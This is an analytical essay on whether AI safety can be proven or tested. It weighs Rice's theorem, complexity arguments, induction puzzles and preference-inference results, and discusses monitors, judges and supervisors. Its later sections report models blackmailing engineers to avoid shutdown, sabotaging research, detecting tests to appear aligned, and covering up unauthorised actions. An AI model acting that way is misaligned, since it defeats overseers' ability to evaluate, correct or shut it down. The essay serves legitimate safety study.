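Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. No checker that always finishes can correctly sort all programs into those that have such a property and those that don't. For example, no such checker exists for "never outputs a negative number." The theorem doesn't apply to "is less than 100 lines long," because programs of different lengths can give the same outputs. A checker can test for that property by counting the lines.

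For harm, the proof needs only a two-line program:

```
run program P on input I
open the floodgates
```

Suppose P can't touch the floodgates itself. Then the two lines flood the valley if P finishes, and do nothing harmful if it doesn't. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether any P finishes on any input, which is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can solve this problem, so no perfect harm checker exists.

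*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a program like this to argue that nobody could fully contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper calls a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict that its program will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a perfect harm checker. The paper also assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, and that at least one action available to it is harmful.

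Their definition requires the strategy to allow every harmless action. A strategy that blocked every harmful action and a few harmless ones would fail it, although most people would be very happy with that result. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checking might leave only an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The theorem allows an even better result, since a checker that blocks whatever it can't prove harmless never lets harm through and errs only by blocking some harmless actions.

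### Whether Rice's theorem applies to containment

Fox (2024) objects in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that containment depends partly on how a machine works. A program could write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer. Its outputs would be the same as those of a program that never wrote the secret down, but anyone watching the memory could have read the secret. If containment requires preventing such leaks, it doesn't depend only on outputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

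Fox makes a similar point about intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues used Rice's theorem to suggest that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. But a version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent than the real one, even if its answers were identical. Speed is a fact about how a program works, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether people could recognize a superintelligence.

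The objection is correct, but it weakens the case for undecidability less than it seems to. Fox accepts that containment is undecidable if it means only that a machine's outputs do no harm, which is how Alfonseca and colleagues define it. Containment is probably undecidable on Fox's definition too, because the two-line program works without Rice's theorem, provided that it can run P without revealing a secret. Fox also suspects this, but on the basis of role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked three out of five gatekeepers into letting it out. That is weaker support, because the experiments are evidence about gatekeepers rather than about what a program can compute.

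Still, some facts about how a program works are much easier to check than its behaviour over all time. There is no general way to tell whether a program will ever open the floodgates, but we can easily find out whether it will do so within its first billion steps on a given input by running it for that long in a simulation with no real floodgates.

### A person as the suspect and as the inspector

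To support their assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". So their argument applies to people as well. Imagine a dam keeper who has decided to carry out some program by hand and to open the floodgates if it finishes. There is a possible keeper like this for every program, so no procedure can determine, for every possible person, whether that person will ever do harm. (The keeper needs unlimited paper and an unlimited lifespan, but Turing's machines have unlimited memory and time too.)

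Manuel Alfonseca seems to accept this. According to Yuan (2021), he expects it will also be impossible to control an AI of human ability, and compares the task to controlling a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can do that, yet medical boards license surgeons and aviation authorities license pilots after exams and supervised practice, without proof of how they will act. If the theorem showed that an AI system can't be safe enough to use, it would show the same about every pilot.

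A human inspector is no better off than a program. If P were the search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an engineer would have to settle the conjecture before approving the two-line program, and so would a machine. As with Gödel's theorem, nobody has shown that people are exempt from the limit. Replacing automated checks with expert reviewers may be sensible for other reasons, but it doesn't get around Rice's theorem.

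### The pocket calculator

Rice's theorem implies that no checker works for all systems, but it doesn't make particular systems harder to check, and many are easy. A calculator that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides eight-digit numbers can be given about 4 × 10¹⁶ different calculations. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would finish in about fifteen months. An engineer could do better by proving from the circuit diagram that the calculator handles each column and each carry correctly.

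*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that a general impossibility result does not rule out proofs in particular cases. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable.

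A single yes-or-no question is never undecidable in Turing's sense. One of two short programs, "print yes" and "print no", always answers it correctly, though people may not know which one. It might still be impossible to prove that a particular AI system is safe, just as set theory, if it is consistent, can't prove that the 748-state machine searching it for a contradiction will run forever. But Rice's theorem doesn't show that any useful AI has this problem.

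Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that proofs about software work only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, while a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would have to be unrestricted. They are right that even a single machine raises the problem if it runs whatever anyone gives it, as an ordinary laptop does, because then nobody can say in general which inputs lead to harm.

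CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about aren't arbitrary. Even an AI that does run them can keep them away from anything dangerous. Web browsers run programs written by strangers without predicting what those programs will do. Browsers keep the programs away from the user's files and let the user close any that hang. Bugs sometimes let a hostile program escape these restrictions, but Rice's theorem doesn't make such bugs inevitable. Work on epidemics, for example, doesn't seem to require an AI to run unknown programs while controlling something dangerous, such as floodgates.

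In a draft also called *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people are confident "for all practical purposes" that it won't. They questioned whether such confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, and added that computability theory can't answer this. The doubt is reasonable, because a capable system might look for harmful actions that no phone app would stumble on. CSER warns that a program can be predictable in principle and still surprise its makers. Both are reasons to worry about capable and complicated systems, but neither depends on Rice's theorem.

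### Building systems so that people can check them

Even if no checker can handle arbitrary systems, developers can limit themselves to a restricted class. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting from parts that provably always finish running. A neural network layer qualifies because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. Any finite stack of such layers also always finishes, so developers can build infinitely many systems with the same guarantee.

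Melo and colleagues next add a judge, a program that approves or rejects each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system gives a fixed harmless reply instead, so nobody has to predict what the network will do. They illustrate this with a network that should report the probability that a picture shows a cat. A final step changes any number above 1 to 1 and any number below 0 to 0, so the result is always a valid probability, whatever the network computes.

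The guarantee has a price:

- The harmless reply is often useless, so a strict judge makes the system less helpful.
- An agent, which acts repeatedly and uses the result of each step in the next, may run forever even if each step finishes. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit on the number of steps, which rules out longer tasks.
- A judge that looks at one output at a time can miss damage done through a series of steps that each look harmless.

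A system that always finishes isn't necessarily aligned. Melo and colleagues point out that the same method can produce a system that is provably misaligned. The method provides a system that people can check, at least in principle. Someone still has to write the judge, which means stating what people want precisely enough for a program to test it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* rules out a perfect universal checker in its main theorem, and it also discusses other designs with similar drawbacks. In one, a simple monitor surrounds the AI and blocks any action that the monitor's restricted language can't describe as safe. In another, proof-carrying code, the AI must attach a proof of safety to each action, and a small, fast program checks the proof. The AI then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

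People already accept such losses when they restrict one another. A bank that requires a second signature on a clerk's large transfers blocks many honest transfers along with the occasional theft. How much generality an AI would lose is an engineering question, and the answer may be changing, since AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs millions of lines long. Stating what to prove may be the harder part, because "the assistant never manipulates anyone" is harder to define precisely than "the pump never delivers more than 5 ml an hour."

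### Why checking a finite network can still take too long

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) observes that it doesn't strictly apply to today's language models either, because they read a limited amount of text and work with limited precision. But even a system that always stops can be too hard to check in practice.

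Suppose a small network controls a drug pump. It reads 100 yes-or-no facts about a patient and gives a fatal dose if those facts meet every condition on a long list, where each condition has a form like "x or y or not z". To certify the pump, we must show that no patient could meet all the conditions. This problem is SAT, the standard NP-hard problem. There are about 10³⁰ combinations of facts, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Cleverer methods solve many SAT problems quickly, but not all of them.

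This limit applies to people too. A nurse who worked through the same conditions on paper and then set the dose by hand would be exactly as hard to check as the network. Hospitals don't need to solve SAT, though, because they can fit a pump that physically cannot deliver a fatal dose, whatever the network or the nurse concludes.

Agarwal describes the problem as a trade-off among three properties of a checker. A checker is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in a feasible amount of time. Any two are possible together. Exact methods are sound and complete but can be very slow. Faster methods can be sound if they leave some aligned systems uncertified. A checker that approves everything is complete and tractable, but it is useless because it also certifies every misaligned system. If no NP-hard problem is tractable,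 no checker has all three properties for all networks.

Agarwal's second argument is meant to hold even if every NP-hard problem is easy. A fast checker can test only a limited number of inputs, and a safe system and an unsafe one might behave identically on all of them. In Agarwal's example, each system has a threshold between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 for any input above it. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries none of those inputs can't distinguish them.

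However, under Agarwal's definition, a checker receives the system itself, including its parameters, so it can read the threshold and check whether it is above 0.05. The second argument therefore applies only to inspectors who can't look inside the system, as people usually can't with one another.

An experiment in the same paper has a similar problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 internal units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method, which tracks the range of possible values from layer to layer, could certify this for a region covering 49% of those inputs but not for one covering 64%. Agarwal presents this as confirmation that no checker has all three properties, but it shows only that one fast method is imprecise. The 32 units divide the possible inputs into at most 529 pieces, and the output changes linearly within each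 piece, so a laptop could get an exact answer almost instantly by checking the corners of every piece.

### Error rates in *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims that settling for a very low error rate instead of a perfect guarantee doesn't solve the problem. Yao proves that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, using a construction much like the drug pump. For problems in the class coNP, a single counterexample proves that the answer is "no", and it can be checked quickly. One possible patient who would get a fatal dose proves that the pump is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that it is safe. Yao adds that the problem stays this hard if a small error rate is allowed, and that society will demand at most one failure in a billion from powerful AI.

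But the proof covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the number of yes-or-no inputs. For the pump, this means less than one failure in 10³⁰. The proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only if *m* is 29 or less, and then there are at most 537 million possible inputs, which a computer can try one by one. As *m* grows, 2⁻ᵐ shrinks, so a tolerance of one in a billion ends up far outside the intractable range. Yao mistakenly writes that it falls inside that range for any sufficiently complex system.

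For larger systems, random testing works. If a system passes three billion randomly chosen tests without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a billion such cases. Running those tests would take far less than 40 trillion years. The result is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble the cases the system handles later, which is a serious limitation but does not come from Rice's theorem.

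Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable, misaligned AI will search for the rare situations in which it can do damage. This is a good reason to distrust random tests, but not to expect the hard cases in the theorem, which are *systems* that are unusually difficult to check. Developers choose which systems to build and can avoid the difficult ones if they know how. The defence would be stronger if training tended to produce such systems, or if a deceptive AI were designing its successors to be hard to inspect.

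Yao's paper opens with an argument that doesn't need complexity theory. People use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for a task. Yao argues that to teach a safety rule, they would need examples that mark its boundaries in every context, which they could produce only if they already knew the full rule. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". By this reasoning, no driving instructor could teach anyone to drive safely, since no instructor can list every rule of safe driving. Learners manage with a few dozen hours of examples because they have an inductive bias that lets them generalize to new situations. They don't become *perfectly* safe drivers, but if that is all the argument shows, it is no reason to prohibit people from driving or AI systems from being used.

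Another of Yao's theorems would mean that robustly safe networks take up zero volume among all possible settings of a network's parameters, so training would almost never find one. The proof relies on the claim that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can make any safe network unsafe. But the proof also treats the safety margin as changing continuously with the parameters, so the claim can hold only for a network right at the edge of safety, and one with margin to spare stays safe if the change is small enough. In Yao's simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies of a very simple kind (0.372%) had an acceptably low chance of causing harm. If such policies took up zero volume, the expected number would be zero.

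### Finite hardware and systems that change

Real computers and human brains are finite. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concedes that a checker can in principle settle any question about one fixed finite system by checking everything the system could do. In the worst case this is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard as NP-hard and probably harder. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ possible positions, too many for any computer to go through. Yet beginners learn a method for winning with a king and rook against a lone king from almost any position, so people may fully understand parts of a finite system that nobody could search completely.

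The paper then uses a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no procedure can certify a safety property across *all* finite systems. The halting problem still applies because the systems can be any size, and a program stops exactly when some finite machine is large enough to hold its entire run. The paper presents this as an answer to Melo and colleagues, whose systems are finite and always stop. But a developer who follows Melo and colleagues' advice needs to certify only the system being built, just as airlines don't need to certify all possible pilots.

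A harder problem is that an AI might rewrite itself after passing inspection. The paper treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and assumes that this rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. It then uses Rice's theorem again to prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

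That conclusion doesn't follow, because a program can rewrite itself and still be provably safe. For example, a calendar program could replace itself every midnight with a version that shows the next date. Its behaviour would keep changing, but anyone could prove that it will only ever show a date. The same rewriting rule could make other programs unsafe without affecting this one. Developers could also design an AI that adopts a rewrite only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe and will apply the same test to its own successors. Nobody knows how to do this for a powerful AI, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

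People change too. Surgeons at fifty have different habits and beliefs from when they qualified, and no procedure can predict for every possible person whether experience will make them better or worse. If only unchanging systems could be trustworthy, patients should avoid any surgeon who was still learning. Aviation authorities deal with change by retesting pilots at intervals. The paper points out that a system that keeps running during a retest acts without a valid certificate until the retest is finished. A pilot who has changed for the worse since the last test is also, in effect, flying without a valid certificate. However, developers can stop an AI after each rewrite until the check is finished.

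The paper argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss things, and one that is strong enough needs its own supervisor, and so on. Human institutions have the same regress, since auditors also need auditing. But a supervisor doesn't always have to be as capable as what it supervises. An accountant who could never run a company can still check its books, and a simple program can check a proof it could never have found. The paper's own description of proof-carrying code relies on this, because the AI does the hard work of finding a proof and a much simpler checker can block it from acting.

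## The claim that no test can show how an AI system will behave later

AI companies test their systems before release but rarely prove anything about them. They expect a system that behaved well in the tests to keep behaving well. In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that nobody can ever justify this expectation. The article summarises what Arvan calls a proof, published in the journal *AI & Society*, that AI safety researchers are "attempting the impossible".

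### Two rules with the same record

Arvan first argues that users can put a language model into endlessly many situations, and researchers can try only a tiny fraction of them. They can't try some of the most important ones at all. For example, no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one would use it.

Arvan then compares two rules that a model might have learned:

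- Tell humans the truth.
- Tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie to achieve my goals.

Before that midnight, both rules give the same answer to every question. So no research done before then, Arvan argues, can show which one the model has learned. (The date has since passed without any AI taking power, but the argument works just as well with 2027.)

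According to Arvan, giving the model better goals doesn't help, because it could learn a distorted version of any goal, and the distortion might not show until later. Looking inside the model doesn't help either, since that also gives researchers only a finite amount of evidence. Arvan adds that a model with bad goals would do best to hide them, so developers would probably find out only once it was causing harm.

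### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The core logic of this argument is much older than AI. Part of it is David Hume's point that nobody can prove the world will stay regular. Bread has nourished people until now, but it doesn't follow that it will tomorrow. Replying that such predictions have always worked assumes that the future will be like the past, which is the point in dispute.

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman added a second difficulty. He called a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. So even someone who is sure that the future will resemble the past still has to say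 in what respect.

Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention the date.

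Arvan's second rule is a version of "grue" for honesty. We have no more reason to expect a model to stop being honest on an arbitrary night than to expect blue emeralds. A more worrying rule, which plenty of people live by, is to tell the truth whenever someone would notice a lie. Like the rule "give answers that raters will approve", it fits any record in which nobody caught a lie.

### The bookkeeper's record

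Suppose a bookkeeper has looked after a charity's accounts for twenty years and no money has gone missing. Her record fits the rule "never steal", but it also fits "never steal until the balance passes a million pounds". No audit of past years can show which rule she follows, and a brain scan would only add more finite evidence. The same argument applies to things without minds. The record of a bridge that has carried traffic for a century fits the rule "stand until Tuesday, then collapse", yet engineers can tell sound bridges from unsound ones.

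If the evidence must exclude every other possibility, nobody can meet that requirement for AI systems, bookkeepers or bridges, and people live with that limit. But Arvan also writes that extrapolating from safety tests to the real world can "never be reliably done". That conclusion is too strong, because charities and airlines do this with their staff all the time, and do it reliably in the ordinary sense of the word.

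Arvan is right that infinitely many misaligned rules fit any set of test results, but it is a mistake to count these rules without considering how likely they are. Together they might have a probability of 90% or of one in a million, and the proof doesn't help us decide which. The argument from the no-free-lunch theorems against general intelligence has much the same flaw.

Arvan accepts part of the comparison with people, and ends the article by proposing that "adequately aligned" behaviour can be achieved only as societies achieve it with humans, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. This may be good advice, but the proof undermines it. Deterrence works only if the AI keeps responding to threats as it has before, and its past behaviour is also consistent with its responding only until 1 January 2027. If past evidence can justify confidence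 in deterrence, it can justify some confidence in tests too.

Arvan's argument about looking inside has the same gap as Agarwal's argument about safe and unsafe thresholds. The rival rules are rivals only for someone who sees nothing but past answers. An engineer who opens a pocket calculator and finds no clock can dismiss the idea that it will start adding wrongly in 2030. Nobody can yet read a large language model that completely, but that is a practical obstacle, and Hume's problem is no worse for models than for calculators.

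### Why people trust each other anyway

The charity's trustees have much more evidence than a list of past transactions. They have the same kind of brain as the bookkeeper and can imagine being in her place. Many other people have suddenly come into money or power, and their behavior, though not always encouraging, shows the trustees what to guard against. An AI system has no such predecessors. A model trained on human writing will have picked up some human patterns, but from fictional villains as well as decent people.

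Over her twenty years, the bookkeeper also had bad days and many moments when she thought nobody would check. A model may answer more questions in a week than she will in her life, but its developers may replace it within months. The developers have one advantage over the trustees: they can put the same model through thousands of staged temptations and wipe its memory after each.

Auditors know what drives people to steal, such as debts, gambling or a grudge, so they know where to look. Developers know much less about what causes a model's behavior.

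The bookkeeper also expects that if she stole, she would lose her job, her friends and perhaps her freedom. A blog essay, *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025), argues that people can manage without reading one another's minds only if they have roughly equal power, belong to a wider society and respond genuinely to feedback. These conditions fail when authoritarian regimes suppress feedback or sociopaths fake their response to it. The essay points out that human methods work partly because no single person can overpower society, whereas a future AI might be able to.

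Developers can punish a model by retraining it or switching it off, but the threat can backfire. In fictional scenarios that Anthropic set up, models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Arvan's police would therefore have to be much stronger than the AI they were meant to deter.

### What a clean record is worth

Statistics can put a number on one of these grounds, the track record. Suppose a system fails in an unknown share *p* of situations of some kind, and testers pick *n* of those situations independently and at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

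*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 clean tests, the testers can be 95% confident that the system fails less than 1% of the time.

The tests have to be independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one story about blackmail are closer to a single test than to ten thousand.

The result also covers only situations like those in the tests. Suppose one in every thousand real situations is of a kind the testers never tried. After a million tests without a failure, the bound on the failure rate in familiar situations is three in a million. But the overall failure rate could still be slightly above one in a thousand, and a billion more tests of familiar situations would hardly change that.

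*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith 2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. Developers can't safely run tests on these, so *n* is zero and the formula gives no bound. This is the strongest part of Arvan's case, and it doesn't depend on odd rules about dates.

Airlines face a milder version of the problem. They can't set engines on fire to see how their pilots respond, so they use simulators. Pilots have little reason to behave well in a simulator and badly in the air, but an AI model might have such a reason if it can tell a test from real use. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda described how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests, when in fact it had realised that it was being tested.

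Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found something similar in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one network to describe a model's internal activity in English and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but its answers didn't mention this. This makes clean test records less reassuring. It also counts against Arvan's dismissal of looking inside models, since the method revealed something the answers did not.

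### Predicting a more intelligent mind

Arvan's two rules would be just as hard to distinguish in a stupid machine. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, argue that intelligence itself may make prediction impossible. They say that to know an AI is safe, people must be able to predict whether its actions will lead to acceptable outcomes. Knowing its goals would be enough to predict this, but developers have to infer a trained system's goals too. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may actually have learned to prefer red floors, and may paint the floor red once it has paint.

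Their main argument has three steps:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty how its own deliberation will end, because it has to weigh the reasons first.
2. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether an AI's deliberation would lead to harm, the AI could run that procedure on itself.
3. So no such procedure exists.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves compare this with the human case. People predict their own decisions with high probability all the time, for instance that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They therefore concede that the argument rules out only provable predictions of safety, not probabilistic ones. Even the claim about provable predictions seems too strong, because safety doesn't always depend on how a deliberation ends, as with the hospital pump that has a built-in limit on the dose.

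They still doubt that probabilistic prediction would work, and cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They take this to mean that anything able to control an AI would have to be about as complex as the AI, and so equally hard to trust. But a useful model can leave out most of the system's details. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without modeling the furniture, and a bank can stop most of its clerks from stealing without modeling how their brains work.

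Greater intelligence doesn't always make outcomes harder to predict. A three-year-old has no idea how her mother plans a working day, but she correctly expects her mother to turn up at the nursery at five. A weak chess player can't guess a strong program's next move but can confidently predict who will win. Both predictions depend on knowing what the more intelligent party is trying to do. What an AI system is trying to do is uncertain, but it depends on what the system actually learns from its training, which researchers can study by experiment.

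### How far trained behaviour carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind on Anthropic's models. In their fictional scenarios, a model could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. According to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

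The team gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training and measured how often each one misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of scenario. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model also reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
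| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because good behaviour carried over from the advice conversations to the tests, with a twenty-eighth of the text. In the conversations the model only talks about a user's dilemma, whereas in the tests it faces the dilemma itself and acts on its own. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In a final step, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

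The last two rows also show what is right in Arvan's argument. Both models scored about 1%, but the one trained on advice did better in a broader automated audit. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its released models. Sonnet 4.5, which had practised on staged temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The blackmail test didn't reveal this difference between the two models, but other tests did, and the difference in training gave a reason to expect it.

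A companion experiment comes even closer to Goodman's puzzle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents used earlier. As Arvan would expect, the examples alone didn't determine a model's values, but developers could influence those values through the documents.

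Some improvements also carry over to larger models, which matters because developers mostly need to know how the next system will behave. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods the agents found still worked on a benchmark that wasn't used to develop them, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure all of these failures.

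The most recent overall assessment is less encouraging. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so developers may catch less by reading what it writes. These findings are consistent with the May experiments, in which the most obvious kind of training also failed to carry over, but they suggest that the better methods haven't solved the problem.

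### What the experiments can replace

Experiments like these can partly make up for the lack of a shared nature and familiar motives. Kutasov and colleagues think the models blackmailed people because they treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to how AIs behave in fiction. Two findings support this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Like an auditor who knows about gambling debts, a developer with an explanation like this has a reason to expect trouble in some places and not in others, which a thousand more clean tests of the same kind would not provide.

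Still, this is little compared with what people know about each other. The experiments covered mostly small and medium-sized models and a few staged crimes. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety, and that they can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after long and well-informed reflection. Hubinger called the choice between them "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude, yet remained very worried about future models. It makes sense to hold both views. The evidence can justify trusting a model with work that people have watched it do, where they could notice a failure and recover from it, but it is a much weaker guide to how the first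 model that could defeat the people who would have to correct it will behave.

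## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants

An AI system that tries to help people has to infer what they want from what they do, much as developers testing a model have to infer its goals from its behaviour. A common method, inverse reinforcement learning, does this by assuming that people act more or less rationally. But people procrastinate, misjudge risks and eat things they later regret. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer who assumes nothing about how rational a person is can't work out what the person wants, even after learning what they would do in every possible situation. If this meant that nobody can learn human values, any plan for alignment that depends on learning them would fail.

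### Five explanations of one diet

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in three terms:

- A policy states what the person does in every situation.
- A reward function gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, for how much the person wants it.
- A planner turns wants into actions. It includes all the person's biases, bad habits and lapses.

Given the reward function *R*, the planner *p* produces the policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows π perfectly and has to find *p* and *R*.

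Suppose Nora can choose between cake and fruit three times a day. She eats fruit at lunch, cake at dinner with friends, and cake alone at midnight. Most people would guess that she enjoys cake with friends, wants to stay healthy, and eats the midnight cake against her better judgement. But other explanations fit her behaviour too:

| Explanation | What Nora wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
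| Everyday | Health, and cake with friends | Sensibly, except when tired |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she eats, 0 for the alternative | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she eats, 0 for the alternative | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Wanting nothing | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed list and ignores rewards |
| Everyday, reversed | The opposite of health and cake with friends | Takes what she wants least, except when tired |

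If Nora is fully rational, she wants the midnight cake, and a helpful AI would bring it to her. If she is fully anti-rational, she has hated every meal, and the AI should swap them all. If she wants nothing, it doesn't matter what the AI does. All five explanations predict every meal correctly, so watching Nora for longer won't show which one is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that outputs the policy whatever the reward function is. For example, Nora's eating is compatible with her wanting to starve, if her desires have no effect on what she does.

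An AI that knew nothing about Nora's wants could choose very badly for her. Its regret is the gap between the best result it could have achieved for her and the result it did achieve. Suppose it has to serve her one meal, either cake or fruit. If it serves cake and she values cake at −1 and fruit at 1, its regret is 2, the highest possible. If it tosses a coin to decide, its average regret is at most 1.

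For any reward function *R*, no strategy can guarantee a regret of less than half the gap between the best and worst possible results under *R*. The AI's regret if *R* is correct and its regret if −*R* is correct always add up to this gap, so at least one of them is at least half of it. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. This worst-case result shows only that the AI can't rule out a disaster, not that one is likely.

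### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

A learner can get around the original no-free-lunch theorems by preferring simple rules, if the world follows simple rules. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations is not enough to infer what a person wants from their behaviour.

Kolmogorov complexity measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of its shortest program. Each explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The fully rational explanation ("Nora wants whatever she does"), the fully anti-rational one and the one in which she wants nothing are only slightly longer than the policy, since each adds just a line or two of code to it.

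The everyday explanation also has to include which of Nora's actions are lapses and how strongly each bias affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human biases would need thousands of details like this. Reversing the everyday explanation adds only two minus signs, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

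The claim that the everyday explanation is much longer than the others is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that settles such disputes contains information that isn't in the behaviour. The conjecture seems plausible, but even if all five explanations were equally short, we still couldn't use simplicity to pick out the right one.

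The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the everyday explanation of Nora is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This is a gap in the theorem, but it doesn't offer an easy way around it, since the special language would help only if its designer already knew the right explanation and built it in.

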